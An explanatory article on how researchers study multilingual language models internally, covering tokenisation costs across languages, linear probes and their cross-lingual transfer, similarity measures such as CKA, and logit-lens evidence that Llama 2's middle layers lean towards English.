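# How researchers look inside multilingual language models: probing, attribution, neuron-level and circuit methods across languages

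## What a multilingual model is and what can be measured inside it

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes and produces text in several languages with one set of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents in languages such as English, French and Hindi, and its ability in each language comes mostly from that task. They do not normally give it a grammar, a dictionary or a switch for each language. Interpretability researchers record the values inside the network, alter them, and try to work out what computation the weights perform. With a multilingual model, they mainly want to know how much of that computation the languages share.

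### One sentence in two languages

Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of similarly built layers that take in a text and output a probability for each possible next piece. Older studies often used encoders such as multilingual BERT, which fill gaps in a text rather than continue it. For example, the smaller version of Apertus, a fully open decoder from a group of Swiss institutions, has 32 layers and about 8 billion weights (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

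The English prompt "The snow is" has "white" as a good continuation, and its French translation, "La neige est", has "blanche". The French adjective has to be feminine because "neige" is feminine, while English adjectives don't mark gender.

A tokeniser first cuts each prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix and gets a vector, 4,096 numbers long in the smaller Apertus. From here on it holds one such vector per token, and the vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden state x twice, both times by addition. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified:

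x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because components only add to it, researchers can split the final state into contributions and trace each one to its source.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for that token and every earlier one. It converts how well the query matches each key into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. In the French prompt, a head could carry the gender of "neige" forward to "est", where the model has to predict the adjective. The smaller Apertus has 32 heads in every layer.

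The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the hidden state and its input weights, then passes the result through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The smaller Apertus has 21,504 neurons per layer, or about 688,000 in all. In many other models, each neuron also multiplies in a second "gate" value, which makes it less clear what to count as the neuron's activation.

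After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state of the final token into one score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The English and French runs start from different tokens and must end on different tokens, and researchers can investigate what happens in between.

### Words in pieces

The two runs may not even have the same number of steps. Most tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the string "she_shakes_shoes", where "s" and "h" become "sh", then "_" and "sh" become "_sh", then "e" and "s" become "es". On a real corpus, the merging runs for tens of thousands of rounds. Frequent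 English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages with little text in the corpus stay split into smaller pieces.

Churchill and Skiena compare token counts for sentences that translators had put into 200 languages. Their "tokenization premium" is the average ratio of a sentence's token count to that of its English counterpart. With the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokeniser, the premium was 4.83 for Hindi and 5.89 for Bengali. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, which has a vocabulary twice as large, those premiums fell to 1.59 and 1.72, but Shan, a language of Myanmar, still had a premium of 8.10.

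Scarce data are only part of the cause. Many tokenisers fall back on bytes, and the standard encoding uses one byte for a basic Latin letter but three for a Hindi or Amharic character. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) trained tokenisers on parallel text and found that a small vocabulary was far worse for most scripts than for Latin or Korean Hangul. Yet Yoruba, which uses Latin script with tone marks, had the highest GPT-4o premium of the languages in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026).

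Newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap unevenly. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) reports that GPT-5's tokeniser uses 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.64 for Hausa, 8.97 for Amharic and 10.86 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Google's Gemma 4 cuts Amharic's ratio to English from 7.36 to 2.47 but barely helps N'Ko. Churchill and Skiena report a lower per-sentence ratio for Amharic, 5.91, with the vocabulary that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, probably because per-word ratios run high for languages that pack a lot into one word.

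Tokenisation matters for interpretability because each hidden state belongs to a token, which may be only part of a word. An English word may have one state per layer while its Amharic translation has nine, and none of the nine represents the whole word until attention combines information from the pieces. Networks seem able to do some of this combining. Churchill and Skiena gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, new single tokens for characters that its tokeniser had been splitting, with embeddings they calculated rather than trained. In tests on 12 low-resource languages, the last-layer states often stayed similar after this change.

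### Uneven data and shared weights

Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data. Meta did so for Llama 2, a 2023 model used in much of the interpretability work, and *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the figures: 89.70% English, 0.17% German, 0.16% French, 0.13% Chinese, and a large unidentified remainder that is partly code. Arabic and Hebrew are not in the table, so each is below 0.005%, as *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) points out. A small share can still be a lot of text. Chinese made up 0.4% of the training data for Google's PaLM, or about 3 billion tokens, according to the table in *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025). Other developers used a much smaller share of English. BLOOM's data were 30% English, according to *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), and about 40% of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens are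 in over 1,800 languages other than English. Findings about Llama 2 may therefore not hold for models trained on a more even mix of languages.

When a developer hasn't disclosed the mix of languages in a model's training data, researchers can estimate it roughly from the text the model generates. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) does this by generating 100,000 sequences from each model and using the distribution of languages in the output as the estimate. On Llama 2, the rank correlation with Meta's published figures was 0.77 for one model size and 0.80 for another. These results support the estimated ordering of languages more than their exact shares.

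Training a network this way favors sharing between languages because the tasks overlap and the number of weights is limited. Facts, names, arithmetic and the course of an argument recur in every language, so a component that lowers the prediction error in two languages is more useful than one that lowers it in only one. *ATLAS* (2025) expresses the trade-off as a formula for the loss (prediction error) in one language, given N weights, D training tokens in that language and K languages. One term, AK^φ/N^α, grows as more languages have to share the same weights. The other, BK^ψ/D^β, shrinks as K grows if ψ is negative, which would mean that text in other languages partly substitutes for text in this one.

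There is some direct evidence that training data in one language can improve a model's performance in others. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports in *UberWeb* (2026) that better English training data raised test scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average in relative terms, and that better non-English data raised English scores by 1.2%. These results are hard to explain if the model handles each language separately. But test scores can't show where in the model the sharing happens, so researchers have to examine its internals.

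### Three pictures of the inside

Three accounts of what happens between input and output compete in the literature. Under separate processing, each language has its own components from bottom to top. Under the shared-middle account, early layers convert the words of a particular language into a common form, middle layers work on that form, and late layers convert it back. The English-pivot account is a more specific version of sharing, on which the common form is English, or near enough, and the model in effect translates in and out of it. They make different predictions:

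| Picture | States of a sentence and its translation, middle layers | Removing one language's components | Copying a middle-layer state from a French run into a Hindi run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processing | Unlike each other | Harms that language only | Disrupts the Hindi output |
| Shared middle | Alike, and no closer to English than to other languages | Harms that language; such components sit in early and late layers | Carries the French content over, in Hindi words |
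| English pivot | Alike, and close to English | Harms every language, if the components are English ones | Carries the French content over, in Hindi words |

As the last column shows, swapping states can distinguish separate processing from the other two, but it cannot by itself distinguish a shared middle from an English pivot. Resemblance to English doesn't settle the question either, because in a model trained on 90% English data, a common form might lie close to English words just because English had the most influence on it. A sharper test would use distinctions that English lacks. French has two verbs, "savoir" and "connaître", where English has "know", so a model that went through the English word would then have to work out again which French verb to use.

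*Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) cites evidence for more than one account of how models handle different languages: neurons tied to particular languages, mostly in early and final layers; similar activations for the same content in different languages; and middle-layer states of non-English text that shift towards English. How much is shared across languages may also depend on the task. In other work the paper cites, reasoning used similar neurons across languages, while factual knowledge was more language-specific.

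What languages share inside a model matters in practice for safety, because developers do much of their safety work in English, and that work can affect other languages only through these shared parts. Resck and colleagues mention one encouraging case, in which training against toxic output in English carried over to other languages.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher suspects that the hidden state at "est" encodes the gender of "neige". She collects many such states and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the noun's gender from them. If the probe also works on nouns that were not in its training data, the states contain information about gender, but this doesn't show that any later layer uses it. Zhang and colleagues describe probing as a measure of how predictable a label is from an internal vector, and advise pairing it with an intervention.

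The usual way to read a state out as words is the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a middle layer's state as if it came from the last layer. This produces a ranking of the vocabulary. If "white" ranks first during the French run, the state points in a direction that the output matrix associates with "white". But the calculation produces a ranking for any vector, even a meaningless one, so the top word doesn't by itself show a step in the model's reasoning. The lens can also miss information that a probe might find easily, such as grammatical gender, which has no obvious token.

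A component may also respond selectively to a language. For example, a neuron may have high activations on French text and low ones on text in other languages. Researchers find such neurons by running text through the model, recording the activations and ranking neurons by selectivity. A highly ranked neuron may respond only to accented letters, and switching it off changes little if other neurons serve the same function. Ranking by selectivity also misses components that the model needs for French but that are just as active on English text.

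Only an intervention shows that the model uses a component. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where F is an output such as the logit of "blanche", o is the component's normal value, and õ is a replacement: zero, an average, or the value from another run. If swapping in the state from a sentence with a masculine noun turns "blanche" into "blanc", the model was using something in that state. Even here there are traps. Setting a value to zero can put the network in a condition it never meets in normal operation, and a small effect may only mean that another component took over.

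Gradient-based attribution estimates these effects without carrying out the replacement. This takes less compute, so the method is best suited to screening. Circuit research makes the most demanding claim about use, that a particular set of components and connections is enough to produce a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model's output stays the same when researchers disable every connection outside the circuit. Sparse autoencoders break hidden states into more interpretable features, which gives researchers new units to examine, but researchers still need the same kind of evidence to show that the model uses them.

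### The literature so far

Resck and colleagues provide the widest overview of this work. They searched three repositories for papers up to February 2025, found 721 candidates and kept 226. Their categories include probing, comparison of hidden states, attention analysis, neuron activation, attribution to input words, causal and counterfactual methods, circuit analysis, and explanations that models write in plain language. They warn that probing, attention analysis and attribution may show only correlations, and that circuit studies, which try to identify causes, are laborious and tend to remain isolated case studies.

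The survey's main finding is that most studies apply methods developed for English, or for a handful of well-resourced languages, to other languages with little or no adaptation. It reports real innovation in the analysis of shared hidden states, in some probing and in causal work, but much less for low-resource languages, where researchers mostly run off-the-shelf attribution tools. "Most" is a judgement based on reading the studies, not a count, and the survey is presented as representative rather than exhaustive. It also predates much of the recent work on sparse features and circuits.

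Word splitting shows one way that reusing a method unchanged can go wrong. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models share GPT-5's text vocabulary, so a tool that scores each input token would give an English word little more than one score on average, and an Amharic word about nine. Researchers then have to choose whether to add the nine scores, average them or take the largest. This choice rarely arises in English, and it can change which word appears important.

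## Training probes on hidden states and comparing them across languages

Researchers usually train a probe on one hidden state per labelled sentence and leave the model's own weights fixed. Most probes are linear:

p = σ(v · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, v is a list of learned weights with one entry per coordinate of h, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the label is "plural subject", p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. The weights v define a direction in the space of hidden states. The probe measures how far h lies along that direction, and b sets the cut-off.

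Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might compute the property from cruder information in the hidden state. But even a linear probe can overfit. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and a linear probe trained on fewer examples than coordinates can nearly always fit its training labels, even random ones. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on examples it wasn't trained on.

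The researcher also has to choose which hidden state to read. For a property of the whole sentence, researchers usually read the state at the last token, because attention lets that token draw on everything before it. Many studies train a separate probe at each layer. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) instead trains a single probe on a weighted average of the states from all layers, and learns the layer weights along with v.

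### Training in one language and testing in another

In the cross-lingual version, a researcher trains v and b on hidden states from one language, for example French, and applies them unchanged to Hindi states. A good score suggests that the model encodes the property similarly in both languages. A bad score could mean that the Hindi states lack the information or that they encode it differently. To tell these apart, the researcher trains a second probe on Hindi states. The accuracies below are invented, for a yes-or-no property where guessing scores 50%.

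| What the model does (invented numbers) | French probe on French | French probe on Hindi | Hindi probe on Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the property in both languages, along the same direction | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Encodes it in both languages, along different directions | 95% | 52% | 94% |
| Encodes it linearly in French only | 95% | 51% | 53% |

Without the last column, the bottom two rows would look the same.

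A French probe can also fail on Hindi because the Hindi states are offset from the French ones. Suppose every Hindi state equals its French counterpart plus a fixed vector c. The score v · h then shifts by v · c for every Hindi sentence, and the French cut-off may label them all "plural", which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test. The plural sentences still score higher than the singular ones. For this reason, many studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and a fixed offset doesn't change it.

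Two languages may share a direction even if a probe transfers poorly between them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar point about probes trained on one kind of falsehood and tested on another. A probe trained only on French will use any French cue that correlates with the label, and may therefore miss a weaker direction that works in both French and Hindi. Training on both languages together can recover that direction.

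Researchers can also compare the weight vectors of separately trained probes, as *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) does for Qwen and Gemma models. This needs no transfer test, but two probes can classify equally well even if their weight vectors point in rather different directions, so low similarity is hard to interpret.

### Grammar

Much of the early work concerned grammar. Resck and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Pires and colleagues as an example of probing for cross-lingual transfer. A year later Chi and colleagues used structural probes, which look for a sentence's parse tree instead of a single label. A structural probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance

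‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

between the states of words i and j matches the number of steps between those words in the tree. B picks out the part of the space where distance reflects grammar. According to Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Chi's team traced grammatical relations to a part of the space that didn't depend on the language. Boguraev and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, in which probes for whether a noun is a subject transferred between languages in linguistically notable ways.

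Neuron-subset probes use only a few coordinates of the hidden state. "Neuron" here often means one of these coordinates, not a unit in the MLP. A researcher finds, for example, the 50 coordinates that best predict number in French and the 50 that best predict it in Hindi, and counts how many appear in both lists. If a state has 4,096 coordinates, two random lists of 50 would share 50 × 50 / 4,096, or about 0.6 on average, so an overlap of ten would be far more than chance would predict. Resck and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues combined probing with neuron attribution in 2024 and found a high correlation between neuron overlap and transfer performance. The method depends on the coordinate system, so a short list won't capture a property that the model spreads over a direction mixing thousands of coordinates.

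Recent probes on decoder models suggest that grammar transfers across languages, but differences in how well the probes work complicate the evidence. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained a probe in each of 17 languages to tell correct subject-verb agreement from incorrect, using the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B at the verb. Across all 272 ordered pairs of languages, transfer accuracy fell with the distance between the languages (correlation −0.66), as expected if similar languages share more of their grammar inside the model. But the probes' accuracy within their own language also fell with that language's average distance from the others, and in four languages it was at or below chance. A probe that fails in its own language can't be expected to work in another, so part of the correlation may have little to do with shared grammar.

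*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers six languages and five models. Fewer probes succeeded when the training and test languages differed. The drop varied a lot between models, but in every model probes transferred between some language pairs. Llama models, which Meta trained on multilingual text, showed the clearest language-general encoding. Features that English lacks, such as lexical tone, would be a harder test of whether languages share representations, and Resck and colleagues note that few people have probed tone.

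### Do truth probes trained in English work elsewhere?

A probe that detects false statements would be more useful if developers could train it in English and use it in every language. Much of the interest goes back to Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported directions in language models' hidden states that separate true from false statements. One of its test sets contains claims such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", but these are written in English, so the set doesn't test whether a probe works across languages. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain why probes trained on statements comparing numbers also work on this set. A classifier trained only on the text of those statements scored 0.49 on the Spanish-word claims, while the probes on Llama 2's hidden states scored 0.97, so word choice doesn't explain the result.

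The most impressive result on transfer between languages comes from *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0. The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, but the score stayed high when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. However, the experiment used only one model, with 1.5 billion weights, and only facts about capital cities. The prompts also differed in more than length, so the probe may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the falsehood.

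In a more informative test, Kyriakou and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B open-ended questions in six languages, had GPT-4.1 models mark the answers, and trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. A probe could do this by detecting the model's uncertainty, so the task isn't quite the same as detecting false statements. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on Qwen3's hidden state at the last token of the answer, for MKQA, a set of translated questions. The final column is derived from the differences they report.

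| Test language | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on English | Probe trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| French | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The English probe scores well above chance in every test language, and 0.04 to 0.09 below the probe trained on that language. On Japanese, the French probe scores 0.64 and the Japanese probe 0.87. The French score alone could be mistaken for weak encoding, but the Japanese score shows that the information is present and that the French probe's direction largely misses it.

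Across all their experiments, Kyriakou and colleagues find that ranking gets worse roughly in line with linguistic distance. This table follows that pattern less closely. The French probe does much better on Russian than on Polish, though both are Slavic. Some of this may be noise, because Qwen3 answered only 13% of the Russian questions and 12% of the Japanese ones correctly, which leaves few correct answers to learn from. English also has no obvious advantage as a training language. On the four languages that are foreign to both probes, the French and English probes each average about 0.75. If the model turned everything into something close to English, one might expect the English probe to do better, but one model and one dataset can't settle whether it does so.

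The probes' probabilities transfer less predictably than the ranking. They transferred best when the model answered about equally well in both languages, and linguistic distance mattered less. A probe trained on French has in effect learned how often the model is right in French, so its probabilities are unreliable for languages where the model is right less often.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found weaker transfer between languages. They trained classifiers to spot wrong answers from four Llama and Mistral models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For questions about capitals, classifiers trained on English attention features had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English. Their score was 22% lower in German, 32% lower in Hindi, 30% lower in Bengali and 35% lower in Urdu, where it was about 0.52, close to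 guessing. Classifiers trained on Urdu reached 0.70 in Urdu, so the final layer holds a usable signal that the English-trained classifiers miss.

Training one classifier on all the languages brought the Urdu score back to 0.67. These classifiers had a hidden layer of 256 units and could have learned a separate rule for each language, so the result doesn't establish that the languages share a signal.

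### Which layer transfers best

The two studies differ in languages, features and classifiers, but much of their disagreement may come from which layers they probed. Datta and colleagues read the final layer, where the hidden state has to favour a particular next token in a particular language. Kyriakou and colleagues' probe could draw on every layer. Removing middle layers from its input made the probe worse, while removing later layers sometimes improved transfer.

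*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in probes that predict how hard a problem is. Probes on deep layers were the most accurate within a language but transferred less well than probes on shallow layers. The best layer for transfer was also nearly the best for the source language. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest English score and tests only that layer on Hindi may therefore underestimate how much the languages share. Measuring transfer at every layer avoids this, provided that the final test uses examples that weren't used to choose the layer.

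The relevant depth varies across these studies. Probes for difficulty transfer across languages best from shallow layers and probes for answer correctness from middle ones, while *Analyzing LLMs’ Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) finds signals about what a model knows in middle to middle-upper layers. The shared-middle account allows properties to become language-independent at different layers, but this variation makes "the middle" a rather loose prediction.

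### Comparing the states directly

Similarity measures need no labels. A researcher takes parallel text, gets one vector per sentence (the last token's state, or an average over tokens), and compares the vectors of translations. The most common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

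Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of sentences. Put the French vectors for n sentences into the rows of a matrix X and their Hindi translations into Y, and subtract each matrix's mean row. The linear version is then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is high when the sentences that resemble each other in French are also the ones that resemble each other in Hindi. CKA doesn't change if someone rotates all the Hindi vectors together.

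CKA is therefore a different test from probe transfer, as a toy example in *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) shows. In English, two true claims sit at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and two false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), leaving out a third coordinate that is always zero. The first coordinate separates true from false. In Arabic, the same true claims sit at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so the second coordinate separates them. An English probe that uses the first coordinate can't tell true from false in Arabic. Yet CKA would be 1, the maximum, because the Arabic points are a shifted and rotated copy of the English ones. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026) sensibly pairs CKA with linear probes in its study of Arabic varieties. CKA can also come out high for unrelated data when there are few sentences and thousands of coordinates, so researchers should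 recompute it with the translations shuffled.

In a retrieval test, the researcher takes each French sentence, finds the Hindi sentence with the most similar vector, and counts how often it is the right translation. Among 1,000 candidates, random guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time. Retrieval accuracy is a closer measure of meaning than raw cosine similarity, but only if the candidates are hard to tell apart. Otherwise, a name or number that appears in both versions may be enough to find the match.

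### Subtracting each language's mean

Raw cosine similarity can be high even when two sentences are unrelated. For example, suppose two unrelated sentences have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the last two coordinates represent content. Their content doesn't overlap, but their cosine similarity is 9/10 because they share a large first coordinate. If every vector in the model has the same large component, every pair of sentences will look similar.

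A large component that depends on the language instead lowers the cosine between translations. Let an English sentence be (3, 0, 1) and its French translation (0, 3, 1), where the first two coordinates mark the language and the third holds the content. The cosine is only 0.1, even though the content is identical. If the content coordinate averages to zero over many sentences, the English mean is (3, 0, 0) and the French mean is (0, 3, 0). Subtracting each language's own mean leaves (0, 0, 1) for both sentences, with a cosine of 1. Subtracting a single mean pooled over both languages, (1.5, 1.5, 0), would lower the cosine from 0.1 to about −0.64.

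*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) examines nine models and 30 languages, and finds that languages with less training data have higher cosine similarity in most layers. In some layers, their vectors are also more concentrated in a few directions. A fixed similarity threshold for alignment, such as 0.8, would therefore mean different things in English and in a low-resource language. Data size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Amharic, which shared no tokens with the other languages tested, looked quite different from languages with similar amounts of data.

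The mean vector is one thing that lets a probe identify a text's language. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), language probes on decoder models did relatively poorly in early layers and better later, while encoders such as multilingual BERT had a dip in the middle. High accuracy here is compatible with shared content, since the language and the meaning can occupy different directions. (Measuring which language's region a state resembles is also one way to estimate a latent language, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) finds that it often disagrees with estimates from decoded words.)

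Subtracting means corrects an offset but not a rotation, and Ahmad and colleagues found evidence that both occur. They gave eight models 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked for a verdict of true or false. They used half of the claims to calculate the shift and rotation that best map each language's states onto the English ones, then applied this correction at up to three layers while the model judged the other half. Verdicts outside English improved on average. The shift alone gave 43% of the improvement and the rotation alone 74%, so their effects overlap. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of claims across languages before calculating the rotation, AUROC fell to 0.62, compared with 0.82 without any correction, so the gain depended on matching the content.

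### From what a probe finds to what the model uses

Before asking whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher should rule out that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. One check is a control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to language, for instance by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The probe can predict these labels only by memorising words. A score of 95% on grammatical number is little evidence that the hidden states encode number if the probe also scores 93% on the random labels, but it is much more convincing if the probe scores only 55% on them.

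Testing a probe across languages partly controls for memorised vocabulary, because a list of French words doesn't help in Hindi. Names, digits, punctuation and sentence length can still carry over. Training the text-only classifier from *How High Is 0.6?* on the French text and testing it on the Hindi text would be a good way to check how much of the transfer these cues can reproduce. In two of the transfers in that study, the text-only score fell well below chance because the cues were associated with the opposite label in the new dataset.

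Even after these checks, the model may not use what the probe finds, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes. Ahmad and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B's own verdicts on Arabic claims had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on its Arabic states reached 0.871. The model had information that distinguished true claims from false ones but largely failed to use it. After the shift and rotation, the verdicts' AUROC rose to 0.841.

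To test use directly, researchers can delete what the probe found. With a linear probe, they replace each state by

h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

which removes all movement along v, and then let the model continue. If it now makes more agreement errors than it does after the removal of a random direction, it was probably using something along v. Removing a French probe's direction while the model reads Hindi would test whether both languages use the same one. In practice one removal is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same information along another direction, and researchers have to repeat the step. The more they remove, the more likely they are to damage something else. A null result isn't decisive either, since the model may hold a non-linear copy or recover the information from other tokens.

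Marks and Tegmark instead added the probe's direction to the model's hidden states while it judged false statements. They scaled the direction so that, as measured by the probe, adding it moved the average false statement to where the average true one lay. On their scale for the effect, 0 means no change in the verdict and 1 means that the model treats the false statements like genuine true ones. Ahmad and colleagues note that directions with similar accuracy as probes could differ in this test. High accuracy is thus a poor guide to which direction the model uses, and some researchers, including Boguraev and colleagues, now search for directions by their effect on the output.

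Probes are still useful because knowing whether a model encodes something can affect what developers do next. Across the eight models Ahmad and colleagues studied, the models' verdicts scored 0.046 lower in AUROC in other languages than in English. Probes scored 0.026 lower, and the remaining 0.021 or so came from the models making poorer use of what they encoded. More training data in a language might help with weak encoding, while a low-compute correction at a few layers can only help the model use what it already encodes. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because the probes learned from labelled examples and the models' verdicts did not. A developer who wants to detect wrong answers in Hindi may not need the model to use the signal at all, as long as the probe reads it reliably in Hindi.

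## Reading intermediate layers as words

Much of the debate over whether language models "think in English" relies on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 using OpenAI's GPT-2. Researchers use it to estimate a model's latent language, the language that a middle layer seems to use. They call that language a pivot if it is neither the input nor the output language.

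### What the lens leaves out

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the residual stream. Let h_ℓ be the state that enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) everything that this layer adds to it. The model's final scores are then

logits = U · norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1}) + … + F_L(h_L))

where L is the last layer, U is the output matrix and norm rescales the vector. The logit lens sets all the later additions to zero:

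lens(h_ℓ) = U · norm(h_ℓ)

The result is what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. This may be a fair approximation near the end of the network, but there is less reason to expect it to hold twenty layers earlier. Later layers may add nearly the same vector to every state, which the lens omits. Layers may also encode the same information along different directions, so U decodes an early state in the wrong coordinates. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift.

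They measured how much this matters by averaging the lens's word probabilities over many texts and comparing the result with the average of the model's real outputs. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open English-language model, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens thus gave some words too much probability regardless of the text. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

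The tuned lens corrects the state before decoding it:

tuned(h_ℓ) = lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the later additions, and the matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer. Researchers leave the model's own weights fixed and train A_ℓ and b_ℓ separately for each layer, to minimise

Σ_v p_final(v) log [p_final(v) / p_tuned(v)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is zero when the tuned lens reproduces the model's final probabilities exactly. In one GPT-Neo example, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible words much earlier.

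But this training target is a problem for research on latent languages. Suppose a model arrived at the English word "flower" in its middle layers and converted it to Chinese "花" near the end. The tuned lens, trained with "花" as its target at every layer, would learn to turn the middle state into "花" as well. For this reason, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the untuned version.

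### English in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler's team studied the three sizes of Llama 2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and 32, 40 and 80 layers. They wrote three kinds of prompt, each with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. A repetition prompt uses the same format but pairs each Chinese word with itself. A cloze prompt describes, in Chinese, something that "is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens" and leaves its name blank.

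Chinese was the cleanest case because many Chinese words are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. The researchers picked 139 of them whose English translations were also single tokens, and repeated the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of those words span several tokens, so the researchers added up the probability of every token that could begin the answer:

P(language | h) = Σ P_lens(t | h), over all t in Start(w)

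Here w is the answer in that language. For "flower", Start(w) includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For "花", it includes the character and the first byte of its encoding. A token like "fl" could begin either "flower" or the French "fleur", so the researchers dropped words that shared a first token with their English translation. The probabilities for English and Chinese needn't sum to one, because the lens can also assign probability to unrelated words.

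On the translation and cloze prompts, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The table shows these stages for the 70-billion-parameter model on translation into Chinese.

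| Layers | Uncertainty of the decoded distribution | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how much of a state the output matrix can convert into word scores. Its square is the average squared cosine between the state and every word's output vector, divided by the same average among the output vectors. During the English stage it was still only about 20%, so most of the state pointed in directions that have little effect on the word scores, and the lens can't detect what information those directions contain.

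Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that Llama 2's middle layers work in a "concept space", without concluding that the model literally translates into English and back. A state in this space represents, for example, the idea of a flower together with context and the language required. It lies nearer to the output vector for "flower" than to the one for "花", probably because the model saw so much English in training. On their reading, the common form consists of concepts biased towards English, and English is a pivot only in that looser sense.

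The softmax function exaggerates such a lean. If a state gives "flower" a score of 12 and "花" a score of 9, the lens makes "flower" about 20 times as likely (e³). A chart of the probabilities would show 95% for "flower" and 5% for "花", although the state matches both words fairly well.

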